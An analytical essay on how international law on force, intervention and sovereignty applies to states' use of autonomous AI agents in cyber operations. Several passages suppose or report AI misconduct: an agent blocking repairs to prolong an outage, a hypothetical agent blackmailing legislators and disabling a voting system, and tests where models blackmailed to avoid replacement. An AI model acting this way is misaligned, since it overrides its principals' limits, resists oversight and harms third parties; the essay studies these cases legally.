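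Support may be broader than the published texts suggest. Schmitt and Pakkam report that officials from other countries have privately expressed the same concern as France about an attack on the national economy. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of the 2026 analysis of NATO members' positions, many allies would weigh severe non-physical consequences, including economic ones. But a state that weighs economic harm along with other effects may not consider it enough on its own to make an operation a use of force.

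### Does force mean violence?

Buchan accepts that disabling a network can be a use of force but would exclude economic harm such as a stock-market crash. He thinks that Article 2(4) exists to stop states from using violence against one another, and that the rules on sovereignty and intervention deal better with economic damage. The Charter's drafting history supports him. It also seems odd to call a financial loss force when sanctions can cause an equally large loss without breaching Article 2(4).

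Governments on the other side point to how much their societies depend on networks. Estonia's president said in 2019 that digitalisation can "lower the threshold for harmful effects". Ireland argues that states should interpret the Charter in light of its purpose, even though its drafters may not have imagined a "heavily digitised world". These governments can also cite a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, in which the International Court of Justice presumed that general terms in a long-lasting treaty were meant to evolve.

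A state can take this view without treating sanctions as force. Sanctions withhold a government's own trade or freeze assets within its reach, while sabotaging a foreign bank interferes with systems that belong to somebody else. The Tallinn factors of invasiveness and presumptive legality reflect this difference.

Buchan's distinction would also be hard to apply. An agent that disables a stock exchange's computers impairs their functionality, which he counts, and causes economic harm, which he does not. Presumably he would consider how serious the loss of function was and disregard the financial losses. It seems reasonable that large financial losses do not prove a use of force, but it is difficult to judge how serious an exchange's failure is without considering its effect on the economy.

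### How much force is enough

If a state's agent burns out a single office router abroad, the damage is physical but trivial. Two international lawyers, Tom Ruys and Mary Ellen O'Connell, took opposite sides on such cases in 2014. As Buchan presents the debate, Ruys argues that Article 2(4) covers even minimal force because it must protect states comprehensively to keep the peace. Records of the 1945 conference support him by describing the ban as an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition". O'Connell's side holds that force must reach a certain gravity before the article applies.

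Buchan sides with O'Connell. States owe the international community as a whole an obligation not to use force, and breaching it can have very serious consequences. He thinks applying this obligation to an operation that burns out routers would trivialise it. He would decide each case on factors such as the duration of the attack, the nature of the target and the extent of the damage, but he admits that state practice is divided.

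National positions lean towards requiring a minimum severity. The United States refers to "significant destruction", and Finland says that a cyberattack must be "sufficiently serious". Costa Rica seems closer to Ruys, since it applies its definition regardless of how intense any hostilities are. However, a government that calls significant destruction a use of force has not necessarily excluded lesser destruction, and many of these statements describe only clear cases.

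If Article 2(4) applied only above a minimum level of physical damage, it would not cover a cyber operation below that level or a similarly small reply. Two states' automated defences could then go on damaging each other's equipment without either government breaching the ban on force, although both might be violating each other's sovereignty.

### The gap between force and armed attack

Ruys's view is less alarming because, under the prevailing interpretation, not every use of force entitles the victim to fight back. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the court in *Nicaragua* limited that term to "the most grave forms of the use of force". The African Union's members, Switzerland and most other states that have addressed the point draw the same distinction for cyber operations. They usually apply the scale-and-effects test to both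 thresholds, but more strictly to armed attacks.

New Zealand's example of an armed attack is a cyber operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling, causing serious damage and loss of life. Costa Rica mentions significant loss of life and the destruction of critical infrastructure. France says that a use of force may not amount to an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. The Netherlands warns that there is no international consensus on whether a cyberattack that causes no deaths or physical damage can be an armed attack, however serious its other effects.

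In the gap between the thresholds, the victim of an unlawful use of force is limited to non-forcible responses.

The United States denies that there is a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. It holds that self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force", and relies on the requirements of necessity and proportionality to prevent an excessive response. American officials have argued that a gap would reward aggressors for keeping their attacks just small enough to avoid a response in self-defence. Cheap autonomous agents make this worry more serious because they could carry out many small attacks. Whether the victim may add those attacks together is a separate dispute. Finland argues that the distinction should stay because the Charter's purpose is "to prevent the escalation of armed activities".

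Schmitt and Pakkam call the US position an outlier and found no other state that had publicly adopted it for cyber operations. That position also affects how low a government can sensibly set the threshold for force. If the United States agreed with Ruys about minimal force, it would have to accept that a burnt-out router could trigger the right of self-defence, limited only by necessity and proportionality.

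### Stuxnet and Albania

Stuxnet is fairly easy to classify by its effects, and its autonomy does not change the classification. The worm is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, and a government that did the same with explosives would have used force. The first *Tallinn Manual* treats Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement among its experts about whether it was an armed attack. Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Both have since published tests under which physical damage of this kind can count as force.

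Iran does not seem to have made this argument at the time. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said only that the attackers had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Russia was building a nuclear power station for Iran at Bushehr, and its ambassador to NATO warned of another Chernobyl, but this was a warning about safety, not a claim under Article 2(4). As late as 2021, Brazil wrote that it was generally understood that no state had ever claimed a cyberattack violated the ban on force.

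The operation against Albania in July 2022 is harder to classify. Attackers encrypted and wiped government data, and the authorities shut down the online portal through which Albanians obtain many public services. No physical damage was reported, so the operation was not force under a test based on physical harm. It might have been force under Ireland's test if the impairment was significant enough, but Prime Minister Edi Rama said that the systems had recovered and that no data had been permanently lost.

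In September 2022 Rama blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. He called the operation an aggression and cut diplomatic relations, a severe step that any state may lawfully take. Albania reportedly considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which covers armed attacks on members, but decided against it. The United States and NATO condemned the operation and expressed support for Albania without publicly calling it a use of force. Albania's legal view is hard to reconstruct because, according to ComplexDiscovery, the country was one of five NATO members with no published position in early 2026.

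Victim states' reluctance to allege force is weak evidence that they thought the conduct lawful. Iran had reasons to play down the damage at Natanz, and a government that alleges force may have to explain why it is not responding more strongly. Still, states have been much bolder in position papers than in responses to real incidents. CCDCOE found only limited state practice, as of 2022, supporting the idea that "force" now includes non-destructive operations against critical infrastructure.

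### Three days without card payments

Suppose a state's intelligence service uses an agent to halt all card payments in another country for three days. The agent doesn't break or delete anything. People with cash can still buy food and petrol, but many others cannot. The system works normally again on the fourth day.

| State or text | Could this be force? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
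| United States, Israel | Probably not | Whether the outage leads to deaths, injuries or physical damage |
| Ireland | Yes | Whether the payment system is critical infrastructure and the impairment is significant |
| Council of the European Union | Possibly | Whether the disruption is comparable to a conventional use of force |
| Government of Slovenia | Possibly | Whether three days is more than a minor disruption |
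| New Zealand | Possibly | Whether "state functioning" includes privately run payments |
| Costa Rica | Unclear | Whether a disabled system counts as damaged property |
| Norway | Yes | Whether the economic effects are widespread and destabilising |
| Denmark, the Netherlands | Yes, although neither commits itself | How serious the economic damage is |
| France | Yes | The target, the effects, the extent of the intrusion and who was behind it |

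A three-day outage is probably near the lower end of what even the more receptive states have in mind. Its effects are reversible, which counts against calling it a use of force under NATO's doctrine. If the outage lasted three weeks and employers could not pay wages, Norway and Denmark would have a much stronger case. A death might also change the American answer, but the United States requires the operation to have "proximately" caused it. A patient who died because a pharmacy refused cash would be a difficult case.

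Classifying the outage as a use of force would often make little difference to whether it was lawful. For most states with published views, an operation that shuts down a country's payment system could breach sovereignty anyway, and might also be a prohibited intervention. This classification matters more to the United Kingdom (UK), which does not treat sovereignty as a rule that can be breached on its own. If the outage was neither a use of force nor a coercive intervention, the UK might have no internationally wrongful act to respond to, and so no right to take countermeasures.

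Calling the outage a use of force would not usually permit a military response either. Denmark and the Netherlands might call it force, but both distinguish force from armed attack. The United States allows self-defence against any unlawful force, but would probably not regard this outage as force. France's position gives it the most scope to claim an armed attack on economic grounds, but three days without card payments falls far short of the catastrophe it describes. Norway says that disabling a state's critical infrastructure or functions may be an armed attack, but only if the disruption is severe.

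Countermeasures must not involve force, so a broad definition of force can restrict how a victim responds. If Norway says that halting a country's card payments is force, it cannot halt the attacker's card payments in return unless it has suffered an armed attack. A government that regards the same outage as a breach of sovereignty but not as force could respond in kind, if its response was proportionate and met the other conditions for countermeasures. States that expect to use disruptive cyber countermeasures therefore have a reason to keep the definition narrow, even though a broader one would make more operations against them unlawful uses of force.

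An agent creates a further problem, because whether an outage counts as force depends partly on how long it lasts and how far it spreads. The service might have planned to stop payments for an hour, which hardly any government would call force. If the agent keeps finding ways to block the operator's repairs, the outage can last three days without anyone deciding to extend it. The agent also has only network data, which looks much the same whether the people affected have cash at home or cannot buy medicine.

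## When interference becomes prohibited intervention

Interference becomes prohibited intervention when it meets two conditions, which the International Court of Justice set out in paragraph 205 of the *Nicaragua* judgment. The interference must concern a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention.

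The court did not define coercion, saying only that it is particularly obvious when a state uses force or supports armed rebels. Nicaragua had also complained that the United States cut off aid, reduced Nicaragua's sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo. The court held that these measures did not breach the rule against intervention, but it gave no reasons. Heavy pressure on a government is therefore not always coercion in the legal sense.

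### Which choices the rule protects

A state's *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain, consists of the matters it may decide freely. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and the international law of sovereignty and intervention*, counts elections, language policy, crisis management and diplomacy among the clear examples. Czechia adds court proceedings, the drafting of laws and the opening or closing of embassies. A matter can fall within the reserved domain even if private organisations run the activity. In many countries, for instance, universities are private, but governments are generally free to decide how to regulate them.

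A matter falls outside a state's reserved domain to the extent that international law has already settled it. If a government blocks lawful speech online and a foreign state's agent disables the block, Schmitt thinks the operation might breach sovereignty but would not be intervention, because human rights law limits the government's choice. He reasons similarly that using an agent in active defence to disable the server behind an attack doesn't usually interfere with a protected choice, because international law already governs a state's cyber operations against other states.

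It can be hard to say whether the rule against intervention protects a particular choice by a state. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence* (Haataja, 2024) treats Stuxnet as an unlawful intervention because it was meant to deprive Iran of the ability to run its enrichment programme. But the UN Security Council had ordered Iran in 2006 to suspend enrichment, so it is doubtful that Iran was still free to decide the matter.

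The reserved domain is the choice the attacker tries to control, which may have little to do with the system it attacks. In Schmitt's example, a state secretly uses autonomous ransomware against another country's only international port. If the attacker just wants money, Schmitt sees no intervention, because the attack isn't aimed at any protected choice. The same code locking the same computers can be an intervention if the attacker wants to force the country to change its trade practices and ship goods through the attacker's own logistics network, because the attack is then aimed at trade policy.

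A state can therefore hide an intervention by having its agent leave a ransom note. The 2017 malware NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, energy companies and government bodies, then spread around the world. It looked like ransomware, but the British government says its main purpose was disruption.

### Two accounts of coercion

On one account, coercion means forcing a state to act, or refrain from acting, against its will. The Netherlands took this view in 2019, when it defined coercion as "compelling a state to take a course of action" that it would not otherwise choose. It added that the attacker's goal must be to change the target state's behaviour. Norway and Estonia use similar definitions. Canada defines coercion more broadly but gives a good example of this narrower kind, in which an operation disrupts a major gas pipeline and compels the victim to change its position in energy negotiations.

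Supporters of this account disagree about how much pressure counts as coercion. Schmitt thinks the attacker must effectively remove an option, so that a reasonable state in the victim's position would no longer consider it viable. The African Union's 2024 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, defines coercion more broadly, as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, and says the victim need not lose its freedom of choice completely. Under that position, threats can be enough, and a failed attempt is also unlawful. If a government could endure a months-long port closure at great cost, it might still have a choice under Schmitt's test, but the African Union could well regard the closure as coercive.

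On the other account, interference is coercive if it deprives a state of control over a protected matter, even if nobody has demanded anything from the state. In the United Nations compendium, Australia describes coercive means as those that deprive, or are intended to deprive, a state of the ability to "control, decide upon or govern" inherently sovereign matters. Its examples include preventing an election and significantly disrupting a country's financial systems. Haataja reports that most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts required an act designed to force a decision on the state, while a minority thought that loss of control was enough.

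The United Kingdom has explained the control account in the most detail. In her May 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, then Attorney General Suella Braverman accepted that compelling a specific act is coercion but said that coercion "can be broader than this". An operation might be coercive even if nobody could identify a particular act by the victim that it forced or prevented. She gave examples from four sectors.

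| Sector | Operations that could be prohibited interventions |
|---|---|
| Energy | Cutting off power to homes, hospitals or banks, or stopping power stations from operating |
| Essential medical care | Shutting down hospital computers, or disrupting ambulance dispatch or vaccine supplies |
| Economic stability | Disrupting monetary policy, tax collection, or systems for lending, saving and insurance |
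| Democratic processes | Changing the result of an election count, or preventing voters from registering |

This list leaves open which disruptions are coercive. Braverman says that operations in these sectors are unlawful if they "coercively" restrict or interfere with something, but her only guidance on judging coercion is that lawyers should consider all the circumstances, including an operation's overall scale and effect.

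Lawfare describes the speech as proposing an expanded interpretation of the rule. The UK has a particular reason to want one, since it does not treat sovereignty as a rule and a narrow ban on intervention would leave many disruptive operations lawful. On Braverman's reading, the three-day halt to card payments discussed earlier could well be a prohibited intervention, and the UK could take countermeasures.

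### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts agree on cases where an attacker makes a demand about a protected matter and backs it with serious harm. They differ mainly on cases where there is no demand or the victim doesn't know about the operation.

| Operation by a state | Does it compel an act or omission? | Does it take away control? |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting a pipeline to win concessions in energy talks | Yes | Yes |
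| Forcing another country to delay an election | Yes | Yes |
| Shutting down a country's hospital computers without making a demand | Probably not | Yes, if the disruption is serious enough |
| Secretly changing a vote count | Only on a strained reading | Yes |
| Closing a country's only port to extort money | Not in a protected matter | Possibly |
| Spreading false stories about a candidate | Usually not | Disputed |

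According to CCDCOE, causing a nuisance "without any particular goal" is not coercion, even on the control account. A state that shut down a few foreign clinics only to test an agent could fairly argue that it had not intervened, though it might have broken other rules.

The control account also casts doubt on Schmitt's conclusion that the port attack's legal character depends on its purpose. Closing a country's only port can deprive the government of control over trade and medical supplies, whatever the attacker wants. Costa Rica calls ransomware that cripples a state's public services "a prominent example" of intervention without mentioning the attacker's goal, and says that coercive effects alone can be enough. This approach is easier for a victim to apply, because effects are easier to prove than motives. But it could make any state's serious disruption of another's public services an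 intervention, and the rule would then largely overlap with the rule on sovereignty.

### False stories and false counts

Schmitt compares two ways a state could use autonomous software to interfere in an election. He calls spreading disinformation a "noxious form of influence" but not necessarily coercion, because voters can still decide whom to vote for. He considers altering the vote count or disrupting voting machines clearly coercive, because it denies people the ability to make a political choice.

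Altering the vote count is the example of intervention that governments agree on most widely, but it doesn't fit the compulsion account well. Nobody puts pressure on the government, and the operation works best if the government never finds out. The country has not knowingly given in to anything, so it is more natural to say that it lost control of its election than that it was compelled to install a president it did not elect.

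Some national positions are therefore hard to reconcile with their own definitions of coercion. Norway defines coercion as compulsion, yet says that manipulating election systems to change the result is unlawful, without mentioning any demand. Austria is more consistent, saying that manipulating results could be intervention if the attacker does it to compel an involuntary change of policy. That test seems too narrow, because taken literally it might not cover a state that altered the count just to cause chaos. I think the broad agreement about vote counts is good evidence that states accept the control account for elections, but much weaker evidence that they accept it for hospitals or ports.

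Governments disagree much more about disinformation:

- Canada and Denmark distinguish coercion from persuasion and criticism, and Czechia says that the rule does not cover propaganda.
- Germany says that disinformation could be intervention if it deliberately incites riots that seriously impede an election.
- Norway includes "hack and leak" operations, in which a state steals confidential information and publishes it to unduly influence public opinion.
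- Austria gives the example of a large campaign of false corruption stories that eventually causes a government to resign.
- Costa Rica says that misleading voters about candidates, polls or the vote itself may be enough.

Lipovský (2024) concludes in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* that campaigns aimed at voters are neither widely recognised as violations nor clearly lawful. Elections clearly belong to the reserved domain, so the difficulty is whether such campaigns are coercive. His main example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as American activists before the 2016 US election. They supported Donald Trump, attacked Hillary Clinton, and aimed in part to keep certain people from voting.

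Sending people a false polling date falls between Schmitt's two cases. The state responsible doesn't touch any voting machine, but some people will turn up too late to vote. That seems closer to tampering with the count than to spreading rumours about a candidate, because it deprives those people of their vote.

### A different message for every voter

Schmitt argues that autonomy changes neither element of the rule, so a state that uses an agent to alter a vote count is in the same legal position as one that uses human hackers. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* also applies the existing rule, which bars states from using AI agents to interfere coercively in foreign democratic processes. This seems right for vote counts, but agents make a bigger difference to campaigns of persuasion.

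States wrote many of their positions with older methods in mind. Benincasa (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, notes that from 2019 governments worried mainly about how social media spread messages, for example through bots and targeted advertising. Generative AI then automated the writing as well. An agent could both write the messages and spread them. Suppose a state tells one to help a candidate win a neighbouring country's election. The agent works out what each voter cares about, such as hospital closures or immigration, writes to them about it under a false name, and tries something else if they don't respond. None of the messages threatens anyone or stops anyone from voting.

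Some lawyers would still call a large enough campaign coercive. The rule protects the state's choice, and an election is a single collective decision, so a campaign might distort it even though each voter remains free. Germany judges cyber operations by whether their scale and effects are comparable to those of coercion outside cyberspace. It says a campaign that significantly erodes public trust in political institutions or dissuades large groups from voting could meet this test. Wheatley, in *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy*, argues that a state acts coercively if it aims to leave another state no choice but to comply, and that it can do this with propaganda that undermines the target's system of political decision-making. A policy brief from Lancaster University goes further and finds "a firm basis" in the non-intervention rule for treating AI-generated election disinformation as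 unlawful.

The argument against this is that persuasion doesn't become coercion just because it happens at scale. If a message leaves one voter free to choose, sending different messages to a million others doesn't take that freedom away. CCDCOE says that merely influencing a state through persuasion or propaganda is not coercion on either account. A rule based on volume could also apply to foreign broadcasters and human rights campaigns, and a persuasive true story might count as more coercive than an unconvincing lie.

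Proving the effect would also be difficult. Czechia requires a causal link between the operation and a change in the target state's behaviour, but voters have many reasons for their choices. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election over foreign interference. A national court can annul an election without deciding whether another state's conduct was coercive under international law.

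I find the argument against more convincing for ordinary persuasion, even when it is dishonest. Volume matters more when the messages stop people from voting. An agent that sends 50 people to the wrong polling station hardly affects the country's control over its election, but if it misdirects 300,000, each with a believable message that uses their name and address, the country may well have lost control of the result. Germany's example of eroding public trust is harder to place, because trust affects whether an election can work at all, but ordinary political argument can also erode it.

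### A lawful goal and coercive means

A state can also give an agent a political goal and let it decide how to achieve it. Haataja imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that is told to disrupt the computers controlling Iran's centrifuges, but not told how. He argues that if the state wanted to coerce Iran, it has intervened unlawfully, even if it did not intend the particular technical effects. The agent's freedom to choose its methods makes little difference in this case because the state already intended the coercion.

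A goal that a state could pursue lawfully is harder to judge. Suppose a government tells an agent to get a neighbouring parliament to reject a trade agreement. Human diplomats might lobby members or publish articles, and neither would be coercive. The agent starts the same way, but the articles don't change enough votes. It then breaks into members' email accounts and threatens to publish what it finds, or disables the parliament's voting system on the day of the debate.

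This is somewhat plausible. According to Just Security, Anthropic found that several AI models resorted to blackmail in tests, either to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. The tests show that a model can choose coercive means that nobody suggested to it, although they did not involve foreign parliaments.

Disabling the voting system looks coercive on both accounts. It prevents parliament from ratifying the agreement that day, and Australia lists interference in the "fundamental operation of Parliament" as a violation. The blackmail is less straightforward because the agent coerces individuals, and the rule protects states. Threatening one member out of 300 might not affect the result, but threatening enough members to decide the vote would take the choice away from parliament.

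A difficulty remains because the government asked only for a result, without specifying the methods. Costa Rica says using coercive methods can be enough for a violation, while Germany requires an intention to intervene in the other state's internal affairs. A government that had ruled out threats and break-ins would have a much better defence than one that told its agent to win the vote by any available means.

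## Whether entering a foreign network breaches sovereignty

The agent that set out to defeat a trade agreement broke into members' email accounts before it threatened anyone. If it had stopped after copying the messages and left every account working, it would have coerced nobody and damaged nothing, so the rules on intervention and force would hardly help the victim state. That state could still complain that another state's software had entered a network on its territory without permission. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can breach. Those that think it is a rule also disagree about how much an intruder must do to breach it.

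### A rule or only a principle

The argument for a rule is that international law already forbids a state to violate another's territorial sovereignty by any means, and states have agreed that existing law applies to their use of information technology. On this view, the prohibition covers computers unless states have made an exception for them. In a 2021 position quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Sovereignty*, Brazil rejected such an exception, finding too little state practice and *opinio juris* to support a new norm that would allow violations of sovereignty by digital means.

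Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, two lawyers who had worked for the US military establishment, argued in a 2017 article that sovereignty is a principle behind specific rules, such as the bans on force and intervention, and prohibits nothing by itself. They point out that the law protects sovereignty differently in different places. Foreign aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, but ships may pass peacefully through its coastal waters and satellites may cross overhead freely. On this view, states would have to develop a rule for networks, and they have not done so.

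Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, who both worked on the *Tallinn Manual*, replied that courts have long treated sovereignty as a rule. Lahmann (2021), in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, sets out their main evidence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters. The court made a similar finding in *Nicaragua*. The UN Security Council also referred to a violation of sovereignty in 1960, after Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina.

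These precedents are strong evidence against the claim that sovereignty is never a rule. They are weaker evidence about networks, because the British sailors, American pilots and Israeli agents were all physically inside the other country. Anyone who applies them to networks still has to explain why sending commands from abroad is similar enough to being there in person.

Lahmann prefers a middle position, in which sovereignty is a principle but states have derived several rules from it that protect territory and political independence from acts short of coercion. He accepts that the sovereignty-as-rule view has become mainstream among international lawyers. He worries that a single broad rule is vague, and that authoritarian governments can use it to justify controlling what their citizens read.

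In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a speech setting out the British government's view, Attorney General Wright (2018) said he was not persuaded that the principle of sovereignty yields "a specific rule or additional prohibition for cyber activity" beyond the ban on intervention. This wording challenges the second step more clearly than the first. He denied that there was a "cyber specific rule", but opponents can reply that nobody needs one if a general rule already applies. By 2020, according to Schmitt, no other state had publicly taken this position. When NATO's cyber doctrine treated sovereignty as a rule that year, the UK entered a reservation.

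The United States has been more careful than Britain. In March 2020 Paul Ney, then general counsel of the Defense Department, noted similarities between his department's view and the British one. But he said only that infringing another state's sovereignty in cyberspace did not seem to be unlawful in every case, which leaves room for some infringements to be unlawful. The United States left the question just as open in 2021, when it stated that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

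In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) attributes such caution to a trade-off. A strict rule would protect a state's own networks but also restrict what its intelligence agencies and armed forces could do in other countries' networks. This plausibly explains why capable cyber powers have resisted the rule, though it does not show that their legal arguments are wrong.

### How much an intruder has to do

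The African Union's common position (2024) sets the lowest threshold for a breach. It treats "any unauthorized access by a State" to digital infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful, and expressly rejects a minimum level of harm. The policy reason it gives is that states have very unequal technical abilities, so a rule that allowed harmless intrusions would mostly benefit powerful states. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this "pure" sovereignty, as opposed to a "relative" version that requires a minimum level of harm.

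France wrote in 2019 that a state breaches French sovereignty by "any cyberattack against French digital systems" or by producing any effects on French territory by digital means. The Cyber Law Toolkit reads this as an objection to any unauthorised penetration. Schmitt calls this approach extremely broad, says its limits are still unclear, and suspects that other states may avoid it because it could bar their own operations. China's 2021 position also lists unauthorised penetration of another state's networks among the acts that may be wrongful.

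Canada considers a cyber operation a breach of sovereignty only if it causes harm. It said in 2022 that negligible effects are not enough, and that forcing someone to reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system probably isn't either. An operation that causes "significant harmful effects" could be a breach. This leaves unclear how Canada would treat effects that are more than negligible but not significant. Germany also excludes negligible effects, but says that substantial software problems may be enough even if no equipment breaks.

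The least controversial case is more than trivial physical damage or injury, which governments that accept the rule generally agree qualifies as a breach. In 2020, Schmitt described the prevailing view as covering at least a permanent loss of functionality.

| What a state's agent does to computers abroad | African Union | Germany | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters and looks around | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach |
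| Makes the owner reinstall the operating system | Breach | Possible breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Ruins equipment that the owner must replace | Breach | Breach, unless trivial | Breach, if the harm is significant | No breach of sovereignty, but possibly intervention |

The thresholds also matter to countries that an agent only passes through. Canada says that working remotely through computers in another state does not by itself violate that state's sovereignty. Under the African Union's position, an agent that hijacks a server in Kenya to reach one in Brazil has already violated Kenya's sovereignty. Renting the server would be different because the agent would have permission to use it, but the operation could still violate Brazil's sovereignty.

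### Saudi Aramco's hard drives

In 2012 an attack hit about 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, which had to replace their hard drives. Schmitt uses the attack to illustrate his view that an operation breaches sovereignty if the victim has to replace or physically repair components. The example holds only if a state was responsible. The rule would also cover a private company, because it protects the state's territory and everything on it.

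The attack is a useful example for deciding what counts as "damage", because the malware overwrote data but did not burn or break anything. A strict test of physical destruction might not cover it, but Canada's test probably would, since it gives the repair or replacement of physical components as an example of significant harm.

That approach makes the result depend awkwardly on how the victim repairs the damage. If the same malware hits two companies, and one buys new drives while the other spends three weeks wiping and reinstalling its old ones, the first company's government would have a clear complaint under Canada's position. The second would face Canada's statement that reinstalling an operating system is probably not enough. A sensible lawyer would ask whether replacement was necessary and would also look at the scale of the disruption, which Canada counts as a factor. Reinstalling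 35,000 systems at the company that produces most of a country's oil is far more disruptive than reinstalling one. Germany's approach fits the case more easily because it can count the software failure directly.

### Government functions

A state can also breach another's sovereignty by interfering with its inherently governmental functions or by usurping them, meaning performing them in the other state's place. Schmitt defines these functions as ones that only states may perform or authorise others to perform, such as collecting taxes, running elections and enforcing the law. A breach on this ground does not require damage to any computer. In one of his examples, an autonomous program finds and disrupts the systems that a particular candidate's campaign is using. He considers this interference in the state's conduct of its election, even if the disruption is too minor to count as a territorial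 breach.

Governments tend to require a serious effect on the function itself. Czechia's example is ransomware that encrypts government computers and significantly delays pension payments. Canada requires "significant harmful effects" on the function, but its list of functions is wider than Schmitt's definition suggests. The list includes health care, which private companies provide in many countries. Canada's example is blocking access to patient records in a way that puts patients at risk.

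The location of the data can matter too. If an agent attacks Estonian government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, it may stop Estonia from governing even though it touches nothing on Estonian soil. Schmitt says the law is unsettled on whether this would violate Estonia's sovereignty.

Usurpation is clearest in police work. Schmitt imagines a police program that activates when it detects criminal activity, then breaks into the criminals' systems to disable them or collect evidence. Using it in another country without consent would violate that country's sovereignty, because only that country may enforce the law on its territory or allow someone else to. The African Union agrees, and says this holds even if the enforcement does no harm. Canada, by contrast, says that remote activities from Canada with negligible effects abroad do not amount to enforcing the law there.

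Agents make this dispute more likely to arise. Detectives who want data from a foreign company can usually find out which country to ask. An agent that follows a suspect's files from one cloud server to the next may cross several borders in a minute and may be unable to tell reliably where each server is. If Schmitt is right, police would have to stop their agent whenever they didn't know a server's location, or accept that some of their evidence came from a breach of international law.

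### Spying

If Schmitt's police example is right and harmless spying is lawful, then, oddly, an intelligence officer may copy a drug trafficker's files from a foreign server, but a police officer who copies the same files for a trial breaches the other state's sovereignty.

No general rule of international law bans espionage as such, and most states that can spy on others do. Canada says expressly that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty, although national laws may prohibit it. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that this view has become "very difficult to sustain" since the African Union adopted its position. Brazil had already said that intercepting another country's telecommunications violates its sovereignty, and Austria's 2024 position covers industrial espionage, according to Kurosaki.

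The fact that states spy so much is poor evidence of a legal right to do so, even though it is the strongest reason to doubt that espionage is unlawful. In *Nicaragua*, the court explained that a breach does not weaken a customary rule if the state that commits it denies the conduct or makes excuses. A breach weakens the rule when the state claims to be acting lawfully. Kurosaki applies this to China and Russia, which have denied the intrusions that Western governments attribute to them. Canada's statement matters more here than thousands of secret intrusions, because Canada openly claims that the conduct is lawful.

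Victims' reactions to intrusions also matter. In 2015 intruders took the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. A former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work". He no longer spoke for the government, but his reaction suggests he did not think China had broken international law.

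The claim that all cyber espionage breaches sovereignty is closer to the view of a large group of states than to settled law, as long as capable states keep spying and some of them defend it as lawful. The African Union's members have good reason to want this stricter rule, and their number matters, but customary law gives particular weight to the states most affected by a rule.

### Dormant access to a power grid

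Pre-positioning is harder to excuse as spying. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a campaign that US authorities attribute to China and that has reached American communications, transport and utility networks since 2021. The intruders "live off the land", using tools already on the systems so that they leave little foreign code to find. General Timothy Haugh, then head of US Cyber Command, said the purpose was to secure access to critical infrastructure and prepare for other activities, not to collect intelligence, according to Straight Arrow News' *US identifies stealth Chinese cyber threat ‘prepositioning’ in critical infrastructure*.

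Suppose a state's agent gains the ability to switch off part of a foreign power grid and then does nothing. The state has already breached sovereignty under the African Union's position. The victim has a much harder case under a test based on effects, because the power supply was not interrupted. Germany says that an operation's effect on critical infrastructure may indicate a breach but cannot establish one by itself.

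A victim could still make three arguments for a breach. It could argue that Canada's exception for espionage does not apply, because someone who keeps access to a circuit breaker is not collecting information. It could point to the cost of removing the intruder, especially if the company had to replace equipment it could no longer trust. It could also argue that the grid is already impaired, because its operator no longer has sole control of it.

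The first argument removes an excuse but does not show the effect needed for a breach. The second works only if the clean-up is extensive, and it makes the breach depend on someone finding the intruder. The third is more interesting, because losing sole control of a power grid is a real loss to a country. But it comes close to treating any deep intrusion as a breach, which supporters of an effects test set out to deny. A state that wants to outlaw pre-positioning would find it easier to adopt the African Union's rule, at least for critical infrastructure.

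### Pre-positioning as a threat of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also forbids threats of force, and a threat need not have physical effects. Skingsley (2024) asks in *Cyber-rattling* whether pre-positioning can be such a threat. Hollis and van Benthem (2021) urge governments to take that possibility seriously in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations*.

A threat is unlawful only if the threatened act would be an unlawful use of force. A hidden ability to open a dam above a town meets this condition more easily than an ability to cause a blackout, because states disagree about whether loss of functionality alone can be force. If a state would use its access only in lawful self-defence, threatening to do so is lawful too.

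A threat can be implicit, and lawyers judge it mainly by outward signs. An international inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia looked at whether military activity was unusual, suspiciously timed, growing in scale or tied to a foreign-policy message. Hollis and van Benthem think similar signs could matter in cyberspace. They add that troop movements and naval patrols usually take place outside the target state's borders, whereas pre-positioned access is already inside them.

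The main objection to treating hidden access as a threat is that it is secret. A threat normally puts pressure on someone, and a government feels no pressure from access it doesn't know about. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise refers to an operation that a state uses "to communicate" a threat. An intruder that works hard to stay hidden seems to be preparing an attack more than threatening one. Once the victim discovers the access, the intruder's silence may start to look like a message, but the intruder can deny that it meant to send one.

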